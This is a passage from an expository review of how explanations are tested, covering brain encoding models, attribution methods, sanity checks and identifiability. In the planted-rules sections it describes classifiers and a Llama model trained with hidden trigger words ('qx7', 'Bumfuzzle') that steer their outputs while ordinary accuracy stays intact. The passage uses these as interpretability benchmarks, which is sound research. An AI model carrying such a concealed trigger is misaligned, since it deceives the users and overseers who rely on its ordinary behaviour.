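Generative causal testing applies the same idea to language. Antonello, whose commentary called for experiments that intervene on causes, was one of its two lead researchers. Each explanation is a short phrase, such as "food preparation", that describes what a voxel in a person's brain responds to.

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) used brain recordings from three people who each listened to about 20 hours of stories. They fitted an encoding model for every voxel, using the activations of a 30-billion-parameter language model. For each voxel, they then ran its encoding model on a large collection of phrases of one to three words and picked the 50 with the highest predicted responses.

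GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, received 30 of these phrases and suggested what they had in common. It then wrote new phrases for each suggestion, and the researchers kept the suggestion whose phrases produced the strongest predicted response.

GPT-4 then wrote stories in which each paragraph focused on the explanation for a different voxel. The same three people went back into the scanner and read them. For each voxel, the researchers calculated

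driving score = average response to its own paragraph − average response to the other paragraphs

The responses are in standard deviations. If a voxel averages 0.45 while the person reads about cooking and 0.05 during the rest of the story, its driving score is 0.40.

The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraphs than to the others; about half would have done so by chance. The average driving score was 0.198, and the increase was significant in all three people. This was below the highest expected score, which noise and imperfect encoding models typically limited to between 0.4 and 0.7.

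The researchers chose only voxels that the encoding models predicted well, and preferred those for which encoding models built from two different language models agreed. Voxels with greater agreement were also more likely to respond, so a typical voxel would probably do worse.

The method also worked on larger areas. In one person, all eight regions tested responded to stories written for them. The explanations often matched earlier research. For example, the explanation for a region known to respond to bodies was "body parts".

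Three of the eight regions respond to places, and each also responded to the stories written for the other two. The researchers then looked for explanations that would activate one of these regions but not the others. This worked for "location names" in one region and "unappetizing foods" in another, but the stories for the third still activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* overstates this result when it says the method separated the three regions.

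An explanation such as "unappetizing foods" describes something that distinguishes the place region from its two neighbours, but it is a poor summary of what the region does.

A search for new, very small regions in the prefrontal cortex had mixed results. In one person, 47 of 73 candidates responded significantly to their stories, but in another only 21 of 128 did. Some of the responsive regions were in similar places in both people, including regions that responded to dialogue and to times of day.

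A successful test also doesn't settle how general the explanation should be. For example, one voxel responded to stories about birthdays, but Antonello and colleagues doubt that anyone has a brain area specific to birthdays and suspect that the voxel responds to social gatherings. The original experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but stories about weddings and funerals could help.

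### An explanation of the brain, not of the AI

Generative causal testing gives better evidence about causes than a brain score does, because the researchers predicted a response and then produced it. But it uses the language model only as a tool. The explanation "food preparation" describes what makes a voxel respond, and the experiment doesn't test any claim about why the language model expected a particular next word.

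The failures show the difference clearly. These are five of the 17 explanations for the person who read the most stories. The ceiling is the researchers' strictest estimate.

| Explanation | Driving score predicted by the encoding model | Estimated ceiling | Driving score in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
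| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | 0.47 | −0.14 |

The stories about surprise strongly activated the voxel's encoding model but not the voxel itself. "Surprise" therefore passed as an explanation of the encoding model but failed as an explanation of the brain. Someone who judged explanations of the encoding model by the brain's response would have rejected one that was at least partly correct.

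Noise could account for some of these failures, since single voxels are unreliable, and the voxel for hair and clothing was among the least reliable. But Antonello and colleagues found that the failures didn't come from stories that missed their theme or failed to activate the encoding model. They conclude that the encoding models must often be wrong about the brain, in which case a faithful explanation of the model will be wrong about the brain too.

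Researchers could use the same procedure to test explanations of an AI model's decisions. They would turn an explanation into new text, predict how the model's output should change, and run the model on the text to check the prediction. This would test the explanation directly, without a brain scanner.

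## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers can sometimes determine the correct explanation in advance by building a model around a rule they choose. If brain-like explanations are more likely to be faithful (assumption 5), the explanation that matches the rule should tend to fit brain activity best. A small constructed example shows that this prediction can fail badly.

### A classifier that reads only a tag

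Suppose a company trains a classifier to tell positive restaurant reviews from negative ones. By accident, every negative review in the training data begins with the code "qx7" and every positive one with "qx8". The classifier learns to rely only on the code. People who read the same reviews in a brain scanner take the code for a meaningless label and respond mainly to words that express an opinion.

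For the five-word review "qx7 the soup was awful", one attribution method gives all the weight to the code, which is correct. Another gives most of it to "awful". All the numbers here are invented:

| | qx7 | the | soup | was | awful | Correlation with brain response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain response | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Faithful explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Human-like explanation | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

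To get each correlation, subtract every row's average from its entries, multiply the results word by word, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares:

faithful: −1.0 / √(0.8 × 8) = −0.40

human-like: 1.8 / √(0.48 × 8) = 0.92

A regression could give the faithful explanation a negative weight and turn −0.40 into 0.40, but the wrong explanation would still score much higher. More readers or a better scanner would only make the wrong result more certain, because the error doesn't come from noise. A removal test identifies the faithful explanation, since deleting "qx7" changes the classifier's output and deleting "awful" doesn't.

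Choosing by brain fit gives the wrong method here because the classifier doesn't work the way people do, which is often what an explanation is meant to reveal. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites film-review classifiers that learned to largely ignore the text whenever it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", and medical image classifiers that relied on marks left by doctors. An explanation that exposes such a shortcut will tend to look unlike a person's brain activity.

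Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) measured a shift of this kind in *XAI-Units*. They trained image networks to recognise objects, such as dinosaurs, pasted onto textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often with every background, Integrated Gradients put 95% of its scores on the object for one type of network. When certain objects usually appeared with certain backgrounds, the figure fell to 53%, apparently because the network had learned to use the background. A person would presumably still look at the dinosaur, so the maps that revealed the network's use of the background would fit the person's brain activity less well.

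On ordinary examples, an explanation's resemblance to human explanations may be uninformative about its faithfulness rather than misleading. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared explanations of three language models with the words that annotators had highlighted as justifying the right answer. They measured faithfulness by how often an explanation's top-ranked words preserved the model's prediction better than random words did. The correlation between faithfulness and overlap with the annotators' words was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. With about 400 examples per model, they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14.

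However, an unreliable measure of faithfulness could hide a real relationship. In one comparison, the explanations beat random words 86% of the time when the researchers deleted the remaining words, but only 43% of the time when they replaced those words with words from other texts.

### Restricting the test to brain-like models

Kar and colleagues could reply that they didn't mean their proposal for a classifier like this one, because it reads only a code and they proposed the test for networks that already resemble primates.

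That reply is reasonable, but researchers would first have to show that the model relies on the same words as people do. Once they knew that, they could find the important words by asking people, and would have much less need for an attribution method. They couldn't assume the resemblance just because people wrote the training text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a model may compute differently from whatever generated its training data.

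A model that usually resembles people can still differ from them on particular texts. Bastings and colleagues trained classifiers on a mix of ordinary texts and texts that contained a planted code. The classifiers followed the code almost perfectly when it was present, but their average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points. Such a classifier might fit readers' brain activity well on ordinary reviews and still rely on the code whenever it appears. Its resemblance to readers on ordinary reviews would therefore be weak evidence about how it handles reviews containing the code, which are the ones that most need explaining.

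Tests with planted answers suggest that an attribution method that is accurate for one model is often inaccurate for others. This weakens one possible defense of the brain test, which is to use brain data to choose a method on a brain-like model and then apply that method to other models.

### Planted words and hand-built networks

To check that a classifier trained on texts with planted codes relied on those codes, Bastings and colleagues compared it with a classifier of the same design trained without them. On texts where only the code predicted the label, the first classifier was right at least 99.7% of the time and the second 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers then checked how often each attribution method ranked the code first.

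The figures below are for Wikipedia comments, which the classifiers had to label as toxic or not. BERT is a transformer, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Norm | 0.99 | 0.29 to 0.37 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 to 0.69 | 1.00 |

The ranges come from different settings, such as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, so a ranking from one model could be badly wrong for another.

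In the BERT column, Gradient Norm beat Integrated Gradients, as it did in Rahimi and colleagues' comparison. This mildly supports brain scores, because GPT-2 is closer in design to BERT than to an LSTM. The figures for Gradient × Input aren't comparable, because Bastings and colleagues let positive and negative contributions cancel within a word. Finding one planted code is also much simpler than explaining why a model expects a particular next word.

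A trained network may also learn only part of a planted rule. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the answer. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Judged against the planted rule, an attribution map that ignored the centre would have looked wrong, even though it described the network correctly.

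This is why Zhang and colleagues set their networks' weights by hand. To detect a colour, for example, three small groups of units each output 1 if the red, green or blue value of a pixel matches the target exactly, and 0 otherwise. The next unit adds the three outputs and subtracts 2, with negative results set to 0:

detector = max(0, red match + green match + blue match − 2)

The result is 1 if all three match and 0 if only two do. Later layers count the detected pixels, so there is no doubt about which pixels matter.

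Integrated Gradients and Occlusion passed this test only when their baseline was the exact background colour, a very dark grey. They failed when it was pure black, which looks almost the same. Another method, DeepSHAP, found the right pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. Zhang and colleagues stress that the test can show that a method isn't reliable for every network of this type, but can't show that it is.

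More recently, Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test on a modern language model, training a version of Llama-3.2-1B to respond with one particular Chinese character whenever a prompt contains the rare word "Bumfuzzle". Erasure, the best of the five methods tested, put all of its positive attribution on that word, while Integrated Gradients, the worst, put only 4% there. Yet both had received lower brain scores than the gradient methods, so a low brain score isn't a reliable sign that a method is inaccurate. A more gently trained version of the model also responded to the trigger word but kept its other abilities. On that version, no method put more than 8% of its positive attribution on the word.

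Erasure has an advantage when a single word controls the output, because importance is then defined by the effect of removing that word, which is also what Erasure measures. It does worse when either of two words is enough to produce the output. If a model follows the rule "velvet or cobalt" and both words are present, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so Erasure gives both a score of 0.

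*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested rules like this on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The question instructed the model to classify a routine medical note as urgent if certain code words appeared. Some rules required only one of the words, and others required both.

Part of the difficulty is saturation. In one of Delaunay's examples, removing one of two redundant words lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. On the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the drop is from 4.5 to 2.8, which is much easier to see. Using log-odds made it easier to recover rules in which either word was enough, but harder to recover rules that required both. So even when the rule is known, the better explanation can depend on the scale used to measure the output.

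Researchers could also use planted rules to test assumption 5 directly. They could choose words that already occur in a recorded story, such as "boat", and train a language model so that those words control its output. They could then compare each attribution method's brain score with how accurately the method identifies the planted words. Repeating this with words that listeners respond to strongly and words they barely notice would show how much the result depends on the model resembling the listener.

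### Scrambling the weights

A weaker kind of test doesn't need the full correct answer, only the fact that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the kind of random-weight check that Thomas and colleagues later ran on their brain decoders. For a simple model,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the output of an edge detector, which ignores the network, looked strikingly like some attribution maps.

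"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of trained networks one layer at a time, starting from the output. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, so these two methods can't help anyone find an error in what a network has learned.

This result casts doubt on judging explanation methods by how closely their maps resemble people's. In Langlois and colleagues' study, SmoothGrad combined with Guided Backpropagation produced the network maps that best matched people's. If Guided Backpropagation mostly traces the outlines in a photograph, its maps could match human ones without revealing much about the network. The calibration in MAPS has the same weakness, since it would favor a method that always traces the outline.

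Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. After scrambling, the signs of their scores were unrelated to the original signs, but the outline of a bird was still visible. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, which carries the picture's shape into the explanation. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 4 and 6. With slopes of 1, 2, 3 and 1, Gradient × Input gives 0, 0, 12 and 6. With random slopes of −2, 1, −1 and 2, it gives 0, 0, −4 and 12. Both maps mark only the last two pixels.

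Researchers still find problems with explanation methods by using this check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from SplitLRP, a variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, hardly changed when the last three layers of an image network were randomized, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the old and new maps. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can resemble the output of an edge detector, but they changed a great deal when all the weights were randomized. The regions marked before and after had an overlap of only 0.04.

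Whether a method passes the test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 is the maximum, so they seemed almost unchanged. But their rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of image regions overlapped about as much as they would by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they show. For example, the maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three regions in opposite orders.

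Differences in measures or networks may also explain why Guided Backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' check but passed a similar one in Thomas and colleagues' study of brain scans.

Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would produce completely different maps after the weights were scrambled, but all of its maps would be meaningless. These checks can therefore rule out methods that ignore the network, but they can't show which of the remaining methods is most faithful.

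### Finding the model that produced the data

Even if the brain worked like one of the candidates, a regression might not identify which one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and data from people who picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures. They compared whole models rather than attribution methods, but their comparison similarly relied on fitted weights.

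A model's activations for a picture form a list of numbers. Avitan and Golan multiply each list by a fitted table of weights, W, which can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers, and then calculate how similar the new lists are. Of three pictures, the model's most likely choice for the odd one out is the one left after pairing the two with the most similar lists.

For each simulation, the researchers used one model, already fitted to 4.5 million human judgments, to generate artificial answers with about as much random variation as people's. They then fitted all 20 models to these answers from scratch and tested the models on new pictures. Because they knew which model had produced the answers, they could check whether that model predicted them best.

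Guessing would find the right model 5% of the time. With a few thousand training answers, the procedure found it less than 20% of the time. With 100,000, which Avitan and Golan consider typical of smaller experiments, it succeeded less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic, and the procedure often picked one model, a version of CLIP, when other models had produced the data.

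An invented example shows how fitted weights can hide the right answer. Two models represent each picture by two numbers, one for whether it shows an animal and one for whether it is red. Model A gives colour ten times as much weight as animals, and Model B does the reverse.

| | Red car | Red bird | Grey bird | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0, 10) | (1, 10) | (1, 0) | grey bird |
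| Model B | (0, 1) | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | red car |

If people choose the red car, Model B is right and Model A is wrong. But weights that multiply Model A's first number by 10 and divide its second by 10 make Model A an exact copy of Model B. After fitting, both models predict people's choices equally well, so their predictions don't show which one needed correcting. Avitan and Golan penalise such large changes, but enough data can outweigh the penalty. In their simulations, the models that changed most when fitted to human judgments were harder to identify.

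Larger models have more weights, but giving every model the same number didn't solve the problem. Restricting what the weights could do made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices. The setting that gave the best predictions was therefore not the best one for finding the right model.

These percentages don't carry over to brain recordings. Avitan and Golan say their results can't show how severe the problem is for neural data. Their regressions were also much more flexible than the one Rahimi and colleagues used for attributions, which had 70 weights per voxel. A further difficulty in real experiments is that all of the candidates may be wrong.

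### Errors that a regression can undo

For attributions, part of the problem is that an explanation and its exact opposite would get the same brain score. Suppose a method multiplied all its scores by −1, so that the least important word in every window became the most important. Ridge regression would reverse the sign of every weight, leaving the penalty and the predictions unchanged.

The order of the columns also doesn't affect how well the regression fits. In the grandmother story, "house" had a score of 4.0 for its effect on the prediction of "and", when it was the tenth word in the window, and 0.7 for its effect on the prediction of "to", when it was the first. A method that swapped the scores for these two positions throughout the story would explain both predictions incorrectly, but its brain score wouldn't change.

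Real methods are unlikely to make exactly these mistakes, but they could easily overrate one position in the window. If a method gave the first word in every window five times too much credit, standardising the columns, as Rahimi and colleagues did, would remove the error before the regression. A user looking at the original scores would still see the wrong word ranked first. A removal test could detect all three errors because it uses the ranking of the words within each window.

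Allowing only positive weights could stop a reversed explanation from getting the same score as the original. This constraint would probably lower the brain scores, for the same reason that Avitan and Golan's restrictions made predictions worse. It wouldn't detect the swapped positions, because the regression could swap the two columns' weights too.

Researchers could also run Avitan and Golan's test on the attribution methods themselves. They would use one method's scores to generate artificial voxel readings, add as much noise as real scans contain, and fit all four methods to the result. If Gradient Norm often predicted readings generated from Erasure best, its higher score on real brains would mean little. If the method that generated the readings nearly always predicted them best, the brain ranking would be better evidence about which method's scores most resemble the brain's responses,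 though still not about which method describes the language model correctly.
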